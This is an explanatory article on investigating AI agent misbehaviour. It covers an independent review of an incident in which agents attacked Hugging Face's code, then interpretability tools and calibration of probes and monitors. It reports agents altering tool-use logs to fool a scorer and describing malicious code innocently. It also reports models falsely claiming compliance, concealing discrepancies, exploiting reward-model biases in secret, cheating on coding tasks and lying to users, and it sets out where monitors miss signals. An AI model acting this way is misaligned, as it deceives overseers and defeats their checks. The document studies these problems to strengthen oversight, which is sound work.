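OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe six days of work at OpenAI's offices. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the raw chain of thought. From these they established that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined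 the attack.

They also checked how complete their records were by picking 100 messages at random and searching the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. Based on this check, they believe that the agents in their dataset wrote well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages, and that the transcripts contain a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. Few investigators measure the gaps in their own records at all, though estimates from a sample of 100 can be off by several percentage points.

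The volume of text was a bigger problem, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. A person reading at ordinary speed would need about 150 hours to read a transcript of 3 million tokens, so the investigators had to leave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents overlooked a large amount of data in one case and invented differences between two datasets in another. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One failed to make clear that an agent had been deceptive when it gave a malicious change to Hugging Face's code an innocent description. Wijk and colleagues did not catch their AI readers lying, but are not confident they would have noticed. Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI called such tools "super, super unreliable" at a briefing that Gioino covered.

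At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained altered records of tool use, so the log did not match what had really run. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the automated search missed some cases the investigators knew about. All the alterations they found were small, obvious tests. They looked for subtler ones and found none. They argue that agents able to erase every trace would probably have left some intermediate attempts behind. This is reasonable, but it assumes that the agents improved step by step and that the AI readers, which were unreliable, would have spotted the steps.

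OpenAI, by contrast, reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile. OpenAI may have been referring to a different set of logs, or to attempts during training. The outside team did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so its own report does not respond to the claim.

The written reasoning was more reliable than the record of actions. The agents wanted to fool an automated scorer that they believed would check how they had obtained their answers, though OpenAI used no such check. The agents showed no interest in altering their chain of thought, and one wrote there that it had successfully tested a change to the log, right after making the change. An investigator could therefore catch a false log entry by comparing it with the reasoning next to it. Agents trying to deceive human readers might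 leave much less to compare.

The investigators could not question the main model or run it again. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI deactivated, encrypted and closed to its own researchers after the incident. This was a sensible way to contain the model, but it ruled out some of the most informative tests. Nobody outside OpenAI could replay a transcript to recover the activations, or change the circumstances to see whether the agents would have gone further. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants such investigations to establish, among other things, whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances and whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. OpenAI still has the model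 in restricted storage, so a later team could in principle run it without tools or a network connection.

### Asking the model about itself

An investigator who can run a model could also ask it what happened inside it. To judge the answer, the investigator needs a case where the truth is known. Researchers create one by changing the model's activations and then asking the model whether anything changed.

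The approach goes back to an experiment by Lindsey, who added the pattern for a concept to a large model's activations. The model sometimes reported that something was unusual, and occasionally named the concept. Models in commercial use raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an added pattern, which is compatible with an actual rate of up to about 3 per cent. Later studies found that changing a model's activations can make it more likely to answer yes to any question, and that models can't reliably distinguish a change to their internal state from a change to their input.

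Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, tested eight openly available models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. He ran the model on an ordinary benchmark question once normally and once with a change to one internal component, such as the activations at a certain layer. He then asked the model whether its computation had changed, how sure it was, where the change was, what kind it was, and what the change had removed.

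In sham trials he asked the same questions without changing anything. Their purpose is easy to see with numbers. A model that answers "yes, something changed" in 90 per cent of real trials looks perceptive. If it also says yes in 90 per cent of sham trials, its answers contain no information. Ferrara therefore compares the hit rate H with the false alarm rate F, using a standard measure from psychology:

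d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. If the hit and false-alarm rates are both 90 per cent, d′ is zero, but if the hit rate stays at 90 per cent and the false-alarm rate is 10 per cent, d′ is about 2.6.

None of the eight models did better than guessing. Over 11,216 pairs of real and sham trials, the AUROC was 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance. Ferrara also ran an equivalence test, which showed that any remaining effect was smaller than 0.15 percentage points of AUROC. This is much more useful than a bare "no significant difference" because it shows what size of effect the experiment would have detected.

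Two further checks rule out simple explanations for the empty result. Ferrara trained one model to report such changes, and it correctly classified all 100 real and all 100 sham trials, even though the kinds of change tested were not in its training. The test can therefore detect self-knowledge when a model has it. He also trained a probe, a simple classifier that works directly on the activations, and it detected the change with 95.8 per cent accuracy in one model and 75 per cent in another. It made no errors on new examples at the last layer before the answer. The information was available where the model forms its reply, but the reply did not include it.

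One model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, gave the same yes-or-no answer in every scorable trial, but its stated confidence was noticeably lower when Ferrara had changed its activations. Its confidence separated real trials from shams with an AUROC of 0.647. That is too weak to rely on, but it suggests that investigators should ask for graded answers as well as yes-or-no ones.

Ferrara only partly carried out two stricter controls he had planned. One compares each change with a random change that disturbs the output equally, and the other checks whether an outsider could guess the answer from the visible text. These gaps would matter more if the models had done well, because both controls guard against giving a model too much credit. The choice of models is a more important limit, since much larger models may do better. A model might also be able to report its own plan and still fail Ferrara's test,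 because a change imposed by an experimenter differs from a plan the model formed itself.

Ferrara takes his results as a warning about all oversight that relies on a model's own account, including chain-of-thought monitoring. The warning is fair for reasoning that a model writes after the fact to explain an answer, but it has less force when the model needs the text to do the work. The agents in the July incident were using their written reasoning to plan, not to describe their inner life to an interviewer, which is why it was so revealing. An overseer should give very little weight to a model's denial of wrongdoing unless that model has passed a test with sham trials on similar questions.

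### What to record

Several of the gaps in the July investigation would have been easy to avoid. The table below draws on the difficulties described by Wijk and colleagues and by OpenAI.

| What to keep | What went wrong without it, or could have |
|---|---|
| The exact time of every action | The transcripts had only approximate start and end times, so investigators had to reconstruct the order of events and check it against 20 exact times |
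| A marker wherever a log breaks off | Restarts of the agents' environments removed some recent activity, and a gap can look like inactivity |
| A second log of commands, in storage the agents can't reach | Investigators had to search the transcripts themselves for signs of alteration, and may have missed some |
| Early copies of any space that agents share | OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained enough control of the server to make deletions feasible |
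| The exact model version, in a form that approved investigators can run | Nobody could question the main model or test it under other conditions |
| A list of which monitors were running, their thresholds, every alert and who decided what | An empty alert history means nothing if the monitor was off, and a dismissed alert can be a warning |
| Reasoning from training as well as from use | OpenAI could trace the behaviour back through training only because it had kept this text |

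If the machine that carries out an agent's commands keeps a second log, an investigator can automatically compare it with the agent's transcript, and any mismatch is evidence of tampering. The comparison works only if the agent cannot change both records, even with full control of its own environment.

Text takes up far less space than activations. At about 5 bytes per token, 1,300 transcripts of 3 million tokens each would fill about 20 gigabytes. For most purposes, an operator can therefore keep the text, the weights and the settings, and replay the passages that matter. Replay should work even where an agent altered a log entry, because the agents in July received only the outputs in their transcripts. Replay would recover what the model computed from those outputs, and the operator could use the independent command log to check what the machine did.

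## Reading the activations

Replay can give an investigator the activations behind a suspicious action, but these are billions of unlabelled numbers, so an instrument has to turn them into something a person can judge. One approach is to decide in advance what to look for and test for it. Another is to train a program to account for as much of the activations as it can, then examine the results.

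### Probes

A probe tests for one concept that researchers have chosen beforehand. Let h stand for the list of activations at one layer and one token. The probe multiplies each number in h by a weight, adds up the results and an offset b, and squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1:

score = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If h were only two numbers, 2 and −1, with weights of 1.5 and 0.5 and an offset of −1, the total would be 1.5 and the score 0.82. Real probes have thousands of weights. Researchers label examples, such as true and false statements, and adjust the weights until the scores match the labels. Running the finished probe takes only one multiplication per activation, so an operator can run it on every token.

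In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found a case where a probe detected information that was missing from a model's answers. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small openly available model, sets of premises and asked whether a conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions followed, and the other half contained a single change that made them invalid. The model answered YES every time. A probe on its activations ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.96, even for arguments whose logical structure did not occur in the probe's training examples.

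A high score does not by itself show what the probe has detected. When the researchers removed the premises from the model's input, a probe still scored 0.82, so it could often recognise an invalid conclusion from how implausible it sounded. They also tested invalid conclusions that kept the words of the valid one but swapped the roles, which removes most of that clue. On these, the probe scored 0.59 without the premises and 0.92 with them. The model had therefore computed something about whether the conclusion followed, but part of the overall score came from plausibility alone.

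Even then, a probe shows only that the activations contain some information, which the model may never use. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the activations and see what happens.

Probes are also limited to concepts that someone thought to label. A company that runs fifty probes and gets no alarm has learned only about those fifty concepts, and less about them if the labelled examples were unrepresentative. Goyal and colleagues' lie detectors, for instance, did much worse on kinds of lie that were missing from their training data.

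An empty probe reading can still be informative. In a second task, Qwen3-0.6B had to check where an ant would end up after a series of moves on a grid, and again it always answered YES. The probe scored 0.70 on paths of two or three moves, but only 0.58, not far above chance, on paths of four to six. The same method had worked on the shorter paths, so the model most likely could not follow the longer ones. The information could also have been there in a form that a weighted sum can't detect.

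### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

A model can represent more concepts than it has numbers in a layer by giving each concept a direction, which is a pattern across many numbers, and letting the directions overlap. This is called superposition, and because of it, examining the numbers in h one at a time fails to find concepts nobody has labelled.

For example, two numbers give the position of a point on a sheet of paper, and they can represent three concepts if each concept has its own arrow from the centre, with the arrows 120 degrees apart. When only one concept is active, the point lies along its arrow. Measurements along the other two arrows are negative and can be ignored. When all three are equally active, the arrows cancel and the point sits at the centre, just as it would if none were active. Superposition therefore works only if few concepts are active at once. With 8,000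 numbers, there is room for many more concepts, because two random directions typically overlap by only about 1 per cent.

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the overlap. It rewrites the activations as

h = Σ fᵢdᵢ + error

Each dᵢ is a fixed direction, and fᵢ measures how strongly that direction is present. At any moment, most of the fᵢ are zero. Training chooses the directions to keep the error small while using only a few at once. A researcher then collects the texts in which a direction is most strongly present and tries to name it.

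The error is whatever the components fail to reproduce. Some of it may be noise, but it may also contain concepts too rare in the training data to get a direction, or information the model stores in some form other than a sum of directions. An auditor who searches only the named components leaves the error unexamined.

An experiment at Anthropic shows that rare concepts are a practical problem for audits. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) examines a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted behaviour. The model's developers had taught it about supposed biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, and to conceal that it was doing so.

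Auditors using a sparse autoencoder trained on general text found a component for chocolate in recipes, but none for reward-model bias, the idea that connected the odd behaviours. In earlier research, auditors had succeeded with a sparse autoencoder whose training data included the documents about the biases. An auditor of an ordinary commercial model wouldn't know which documents to include.

### Turning activations into text

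A natural language autoencoder replaces the fixed list of components with ordinary sentences. The researchers start with two copies of the model they want to examine. The first copy, the activation verbalizer, receives one activation vector h in place of a word and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the activation reconstructor, receives only the description and has to produce the original activations from it. Training minimises the average squared difference between the original and the reconstruction:

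loss = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

A description counts as good if the second copy can recover h from it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of the loss to the average of ‖h − h̄‖², where h̄ is the mean activation vector. Always guessing the mean scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. Their autoencoders reached 0.3 to 0.4 after a warm-up on summaries from another Claude model, and 0.6 to 0.8 after full training.

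The training objective does not require the descriptions to be true, or even readable, so the two copies could have developed a private code that looks like English but means something else. To check, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information was probably in the plain meaning of the text.

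The descriptions have helped to explain some strange behaviour. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English messages. Russian appeared in the descriptions long before the model wrote any, as if it had taken the user for a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language. In another case, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use a macro, used one anyway, and added a line to its code claiming that it hadn't. The descriptions referred to misleading a grader, but the model's written output never did.

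The descriptions also contain false statements. One description of a short poem about a carrot included, as a quotation, a line about wearing a white jacket that was nowhere in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about the general theme are right more often than names or quotations, and that a statement is more likely to be true if it recurs at several neighbouring tokens. The rate of false statements stayed about the same as the reconstructions improved.

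A false statement about what the model is planning is much harder to catch than an invented quotation, which anyone can check against the transcript, so the researchers look for support from a second instrument. In one test, they required Opus 4.6 to use a calculator they had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand. An analysis using sparse autoencoder components supported this, showing that a component for numbers ending in 91 had outweighed one for numbers ending in 92. Words about deception appeared in the descriptions only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers take this to mean that the model registered the mismatch at that point and had not planned to deceive anyone.

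Editing a description is another way to test it. When Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", reconstructed activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often ended on "mouse" or "house". The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were garbled.

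The word "mouse" was in the edited text, so the edit may just have made the model more likely to write it. A second test avoids this problem. The model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common, although neither word names a number. This is better evidence that the description captured something the model was using. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the set-up, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

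### Signs that a model recognises a test

So far, the most important use of these descriptions is to look for evaluation awareness that a model does not put into words. In a simulated blackmail test, one description read "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", but the model never mentioned a test in its written reasoning. Anthropic reports such signs on 16 per cent of tests for destructive actions while coding, although the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The figure was 26 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming problems, and below 1 per cent for real claude.ai conversations whose users had agreed to let the company train on them.

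The figures of 16 and 26 per cent are the shares of transcripts that were flagged, not how sure the model was that it was in a test. For each transcript, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses, generated a description for each, and had another model check whether it referred to an evaluation. A single positive description was enough to flag the transcript. If the checker wrongly flagged one harmless description in 1,000, this rule would flag about 5 per cent of harmless transcripts. The low rate on real conversations suggests that false alarms are rarer than that, at least in ordinary text.

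Programming sessions are a closer comparison for the coding tests. The method flagged 2 of 50 internal sessions, both about designing evaluations. With so few sessions, the true rate could be between about 0.5 and 14 per cent. The 26 per cent on SWE-bench Verified is well above this range, but the 16 per cent on destructive coding is only just above it.

Nobody can observe what the model believes, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the readings change as expected. Strengthening the model's internal pattern for being in a test raised the readings on all six evaluations they tried, and weakening it lowered them. When they made the prompts of eleven evaluations look more realistic, the readings fell or stayed the same. The measure is therefore useful for comparing evaluations, which is how the researchers recommend using it.

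The blackmail test also shows how the instrument can miss evaluation awareness. The model stated its suspicion of a test more often than the descriptions showed it. Sampling explains part of the gap. If the relevant passage takes up 20 tokens of a 3,000-token response, a random sample of 50 tokens has only about a 28 per cent chance of including any of them. But the descriptions did not mention the suspicion even at tokens right next to where the model wrote it. If these descriptions show no evaluation awareness, that is weak evidence that there was none.

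The choice of layer matters too. In the Haiku model with the planted behaviour, descriptions from just before the middle of the network mentioned reward-model bias, while those from two-thirds of the way through mentioned individual biases but not reward-model bias. Checking every layer and every token would solve both problems but take too much computation. One of the 3-million-token transcripts from the Hugging Face investigation would need about 1.5 billion tokens of description per layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider anything over about 10,000 tokens impractical.

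### What a model is poised to say

The Jacobian lens does not need a second language model. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study from Anthropic, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) start by asking which words a model would become more likely to write, now or later, if someone nudged its activations at a given layer.

The answer for one text is a table of rates of change called a Jacobian matrix. It lists how much each number in the last layer would change, at this token and at later ones, for a small change in each number at the layer under study. Because this also depends on what the particular text is about, the researchers average over positions in 1,000 texts:

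J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), for all t′ ≥ t

Multiplying h by J gives an estimate of what these activations tend to contribute to the last layer. The model's output step then converts the result into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the highest-scoring tokens are the reading. An older method, the logit lens, applies the output step directly to h. It works well in late layers but often gives nonsense in early ones.

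For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. On the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 at successively later layers of Claude Opus 4.5.

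In the blackmail scenario, the lens showed "leverage", "threat" and "shutdown", and also "fake" and "fictional", as Sonnet 4.5 read the emails and before it had written anything. When the researchers removed the patterns for "fake", "fictional" and related words, the share of responses that openly identified the scenario as a test dropped from 71 to 3 per cent, and attempts at blackmail rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. The model still refused on ethical grounds in most responses, but without the change it had attempted no blackmail partly because it recognised the test.

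The lens shows which concepts are active, but not whether the model is considering an action or rejecting it, so an auditor should not treat the words in a reading as a plan. Chalmers points out the same weakness in partial decoding. Just before Sonnet 4.5 replied, the reading included "threatening" and "murder", yet the unaltered model never attempted blackmail in those 180 runs.

Two models with planted behaviours show how much an empty reading depends on the choice of instrument and test:

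- One had learned to exploit reward-model biases in secret, like the Haiku model above. At the start of its replies, the lens showed "reward" and "bias" even for questions as neutral as "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the planted behaviour. The logit lens, applied to the same activations, showed neither word.
- The other had learned to cheat on programming tasks. On ordinary coding requests, the lens showed words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud". On requests that did not involve code, it showed nothing unusual.

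An auditor would have found nothing in the first model by using the wrong lens, or in the second by using the right lens but asking only conversational questions.

The basic lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings from the first third of the layers are mostly meaningless. More seriously, models can do routine work without the patterns the lens detects. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and swapped the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model said the passage was in French, but when asked to continue it, wrote fluent Spanish. In another experiment, the model tracked line length to break lines in the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens until someone asked for the count. The researchers warn that the lens might also fail to detect a sufficiently practised harmful behaviour.

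The study borrows the idea of a "global workspace" from a theory of the human brain, in which a small share of the brain's information becomes available for speech and flexible reasoning. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, question Gurnee and colleagues' finding that about 25 lens patterns are active at once in a typical layer. They suspect that the method inflates this number because it counts output tokens, several of which may describe the same thing. Analyses done after their first draft support this suspicion, with only one or two coherent ideas per layer and about six in total. "Fake", "fraud" and "fictional" in one reading may therefore be a single assessment and should not count as three independent pieces of evidence.

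They also mention earlier research in which a language model's explanation of how it added two numbers had little to do with how it actually added them. They suspect, but don't claim to have shown, that the patterns in the lens have a similar limitation. If so, the lens could show how the model is ready to describe its own computation, even when that description is wrong.

### Why a good reconstruction can miss what matters

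The patterns that the lens detects accounted for at most 10 per cent of the variance in the activations at any layer. To find out how much these patterns matter, Gurnee and colleagues took the model's internal pattern for a concept, such as a sport or a country, and split it into the part that the lens can detect and the rest. They swapped each part separately for the corresponding part of another concept.

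| Task | Share of the pattern's variance in the lens part | Swaps that worked, lens part | Swaps that worked, remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an item the model has chosen | 6–7% | 59% | 5% |
| Reasoning through an unstated fact, like the spider | 10–15% | 61% | 28% |

A swap succeeded in the first task if it brought the new item into the model's five most likely answers, and in the second if it made the new answer the most likely one. The researchers made the changes in the first task equally large, so the lens part's greater success there was not due to a larger change. When they held the lens part fixed in the second task, the remainder's success rate fell from 28 to 6 per cent, which suggests that most of the remainder's effect came through the lens part. A small pattern can have a large effect because later layers amplify it. In the middle of the network, the next block of computation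 amplified lens patterns roughly ten times as strongly as random ones.

A reconstruction score measures how much of the activations' variance an instrument reproduces, and does not account for this amplification. Suppose the activations consist of two independent parts, one with 94 per cent of the variance and the other with 6 per cent. An instrument that reproduces the first part perfectly and replaces the second with its average explains 94 per cent of the variance. If the model's next decision depends only on the second part, the instrument has lost all the information relevant to that decision.

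The natural language autoencoders leave 20 to 40 per cent of the variance unexplained, at least twice as much as all the lens patterns together account for. They could therefore be losing those patterns, though their descriptions of plans and suspicions suggest that they keep some of them. Some sparse autoencoder components also point in the same directions as lens patterns. The overall score can't show whether an instrument has kept the part that matters. Of the three autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared, the one for Opus 4.6 had the lowest reconstruction scores but did best on four of five tests of whether the descriptions contained information known to be in the activations. The three models differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

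A better check is to replace the original activations with the reconstruction and see whether the model behaves the same way. Here too, the result depends on which behaviour is tested. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest lens patterns at each token, except those for words the model was about to write. In the heaviest version, accuracy on questions that need two reasoning steps fell almost to zero. Scores for judging the mood of a text or answering multiple-choice knowledge questions hardly changed, and the model still wrote fluently. Someone who checked only whether the model could still predict ordinary text might conclude that little was missing.

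The model also did much better on maths problems when it could write out its reasoning than when it had to answer directly. The researchers suggest that writing the steps reduces the need to hold them internally. This fits the case for chain-of-thought monitoring, and it means the lens may be most useful when a model reasons without writing.

### When activations add something to the answer

Activations take a lot of space to store and are awkward to obtain, so an overseer should know how much they add to readings that are easier to get. In the logic experiment of Villuri and colleagues, most of the knowledge that the probe found was also in the model's logits, though the model's answers contained none of it. The researchers subtracted the logit for NO from the logit for YES and checked how well the difference separated valid conclusions from invalid ones.

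| Reading | 0.6 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written answer (accuracy) | 50% | 93% | 85% |
| Difference between the YES and NO logits (AUROC) | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Probe on the activations (AUROC) | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

In the smallest model, the difference was positive for all 1,200 conclusions, so the answer was always YES. But the difference was usually larger for valid conclusions, and moving the cut-off from zero to a value chosen using other arguments raised accuracy from 50 to 81 per cent. So did putting four worked examples in the prompt, which requires no special access. The largest model's written answers were worse than the middle one's mainly because 113 of them contained neither YES nor NO.

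The probe's advantage over the logits shrank from 0.076 in the smallest model to 0.008 in the largest. A probe gave the right verdict on 63 per cent of the 82 conclusions that the 4-billion-parameter model got wrong.

Li, Ma and Wang (2026) reached a similar result with a more demanding comparison in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*. They built the best error detector they could without activations, using the prompt, the text and format of the answer, the token probabilities, and the consistency of repeated answers. They then added the activations of two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters and measured the improvement.

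One task was to recall the catalogue identifiers of software weaknesses and attack techniques, which models sometimes invent. For Qwen, the 7-billion-parameter model, the detector reached an AUROC of 0.99 without activations, compared with 0.94 for activations alone. Adding activations to the detector improved the result by less than 0.01 for both models. On multiple-choice questions, activations added about 0.03 for Qwen and 0.04 for the other model, Llama, when the detector could also use the full text of the model's responses.

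Li and colleagues also show how a study can overstate the value of activations. When they left out the token probabilities and the consistency of repeated answers, the activations appeared to add more, but the combined detector got worse. Villuri and colleagues studied models that wrote out their own conclusions. In the 4-billion-parameter model, ten visible features of the answer, such as length and format, predicted correctness better than activations did, with an AUROC of 0.95 against 0.82. The models mostly failed by writing fragments, which a reader could spot without a probe.

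These results should make overseers sceptical of a probe's accuracy when it isn't compared with what the outputs alone would have achieved. They are weaker evidence about deception, because both studies looked at mistakes by fairly small models that had no reason to hide anything. A model's token probabilities often show when it is unsure of an answer, but a model that gives a wrong answer on purpose may look confident. In Goyal and colleagues' lie-detection experiments, adding one hidden layer improved detection even with 3,000 training transcripts.

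Evaluation awareness is probably a better case for internal access, since the model often wrote nothing about it. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that a probe might also detect it, and so might asking the model afterwards whether the transcript came from a test. They point out that a follow-up question could prompt the model to work out something it had not considered before, and that a deceptive model could lie. Both objections are reasonable, but they did not measure how well the question works, so we don't know how much of the 16 or 26 per cent this simpler method would have found.

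Overseers who see only text can start by varying the prompt and asking the provider for token probabilities. Activations are worth the extra effort when two internal states that matter would produce the same text and the same probabilities, or when there are few labelled examples. A hidden layer helped Goyal and colleagues' lie detectors much more with 100 training transcripts than with 3,000.

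## Calibrating an instrument with known cases

A score from a monitor or a probe means little until someone has tested the instrument on cases where the answer is already known. Chemists call a sample that lacks the substance they are looking for a blank, and one that certainly contains it a positive control. An overseer might use transcripts of honest work as blanks, to see how high the score gets when there is nothing to find, and transcripts that contain a lie as positive controls, to see whether the instrument responds at all.

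### The detection limit

In 1968, the chemist Lloyd Currie applied eight common methods of calculating a "detection limit" to the same measurement, a ten-minute count of a radioactive source. The results differed by a factor of nearly 1,000, according to *Limits for Qualitative Detection and Quantitative Determination*, an account from NIST, the US standards institute where Currie worked. He proposed definitions that chemists still use. The critical level is the reading above which an analyst reports a detection. The detection limit is the true amount that will usually produce a reading above the critical level.

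Suppose readings on blanks scatter around zero in a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the analyst accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and a 5 per cent risk of a miss. Then

critical level = 1.645σ

detection limit = 1.645σ + 1.645σ = 3.29σ

Only 5 per cent of blanks read above 1.645σ. But if a sample's true amount is exactly 1.645σ, noise puts half of the readings below that threshold, and the analyst misses those samples. The true amount has to be another 1.645σ higher before the analyst misses only 5 per cent.

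The same arithmetic works for a probe. Suppose its scores on honest transcripts have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its scores on dishonest transcripts have a higher mean and the same standard deviation.

| Threshold | False alarm rate | Sensitivity, mean signal of 1 | Sensitivity, mean signal of 3.29 | False alarms per million honest transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.645 | 5% | 26% | 95% | 50,000 |
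| 2.326 | 1% | 9% | 83% | 10,000 |
| 3.719 | 0.01% | 0.3% | 33% | 100 |

A company that handles a million transcripts a day would probably find 10,000 false alarms a day unmanageable. If it raises the threshold until only 100 a day remain, the probe misses two thirds of the signals it was supposed to catch. Raising the threshold therefore makes an empty result weaker evidence that the signal is absent.

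Averaging n independent readings of the same process divides the noise by √n. With eleven readings, a mean signal of 1 would reach the detection limit. Averaging the scores of neighbouring tokens from one transcript would reduce the noise much less, because those scores tend to rise and fall together.

### Why a high AUROC is not enough

Researchers usually report a probe's AUROC, which takes every threshold into account, including those no operator could use in practice. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) show in *AgentDecept* how much this measure can hide. They gave AI agents everyday jobs in simulated apps, under pressures such as tool failures and limits on how often they could query a service. One agent could not read a return label, so it wrote its own file under the original name, emailed it, and told the user it had sent the printable label.

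They then trained a probe to detect false claims of this kind. Its AUROC was 0.979. It detected 56.8 per cent of these claims at a false alarm rate of 2 per cent, but only 18.9 per cent at a rate of 1 per cent.

If the scores had followed two bell curves of equal width, a probe with this AUROC would have caught about 71 per cent of cases at a 1 per cent false alarm rate. The real scores evidently did not follow that pattern. The top 1 per cent of honest transcripts scored higher than about four in five of the dishonest ones, so at that rate the probe caught only about one in five. An overseer should therefore measure the false alarm rate on real blanks rather than calculate it from a formula. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 per cent, an overseer needs about 300 blanks without a single alarm. For a rate below 0.01 per cent, an overseer needs about 30,000.

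The blanks should also be as long as the transcripts the probe will monitor. Zhang and colleagues score each transcript by its highest-scoring token, so the false alarm rate rises with the number of tokens checked, as it does in the searches for evaluation awareness.

The probe used the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash, an openly available model, as it processed transcripts written by other models. The probe therefore measured what a reader could work out from the transcript, and a probe on the acting model itself might do better or worse.

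### Signals that are rare or weak

A signal can also fall below the detection limit because few of the examples contain it. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) describes an auditor who wants to know whether a model's activations encode gender. Her probe has an AUROC of 1.0 on pairs such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor". For the same model, the AUROC falls to 0.70 on ordinary text, where about seven sentences in ten give no clue to gender, and to 0.55 on a sample of 100 sentences with even fewer clues.

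The drop occurs because AUROC depends on ranking random pairs correctly. Suppose a share α of sentences contains a clue and the probe recognises every clue perfectly. It then has to guess only when neither sentence in the pair contains one, and half of those guesses are wrong:

AUROC = 1 − (1 − α)²/2

This perfect probe scores only 0.755 when 30 per cent of sentences contain clues, and 0.595 when 10 per cent do. Hai and Li's full formula also covers probes that sometimes misread a clue.

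The size of the sample determines whether such a score stands out from chance. With 50 sentences in each group, the AUROC of a probe that has nothing to detect varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.058, so 0.55 is less than one standard deviation from guessing. For 5 per cent risks of a false alarm and a miss, Hai and Li estimate the smallest detectable share of sentences with clues as

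α* ≈ 2.05 × 3.29 / (s√n)

where n is the number of test sentences and s is the distance between the two groups in standard deviations. The 3.29 is the same number as in Currie's definition. If s is 2, an auditor with 100 sentences can detect gender information only if at least 34 per cent of them contain a clue. With 10,000 sentences, 3.4 per cent is enough. Below that limit, Hai and Li want auditors to write "underpowered" and not "unbiased". The same reasoning applies to an agent that plans something harmful in one transcript out of fifty.

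When no formula fits, researchers can add a signal of known strength to real data and see how strong it must be before the test detects it. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), for example, reports a negative result from 148 checkpoints, which are saved states of networks in training. The researchers then mixed in an artificial signal at increasing strengths. Their test detected it reliably only once it was about 7.7 times as strong as what they had measured in the real data. The negative result therefore rules out a strong signal of the kind they injected. They make no claim about weaker ones, and a signal of some other form might go undetected at any strength.

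### A position where the instrument cannot see

*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) collects six measurements that looked like discoveries about language models but turned out to result from faults in the instrument. One of them would have led to a report that something was absent when it was present.

The researchers studied what a model draws on when it refuses a harmful request, and asked, among other things, whether its internal direction for refusing lies among its directions for moral concepts. Three moral directions define a small subspace of the activations, and the instrument measures how much of another direction's length falls inside it, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The natural place to measure was the last token before the model's reply, where the direction for refusing or complying is defined. A low score there would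 suggest that refusal has little to do with the model's moral concepts.

The positive controls were moral directions, each left out in turn and measured against the others. They should have scored high, but in OLMo-3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, they scored between 0.40 and 0.47. The blanks were random directions, drawn to vary in the same way as the model's activations, and 5 per cent of them scored above 0.557. The moral directions did not stand out from the random ones, so a low score for refusal at this token would have proved nothing.

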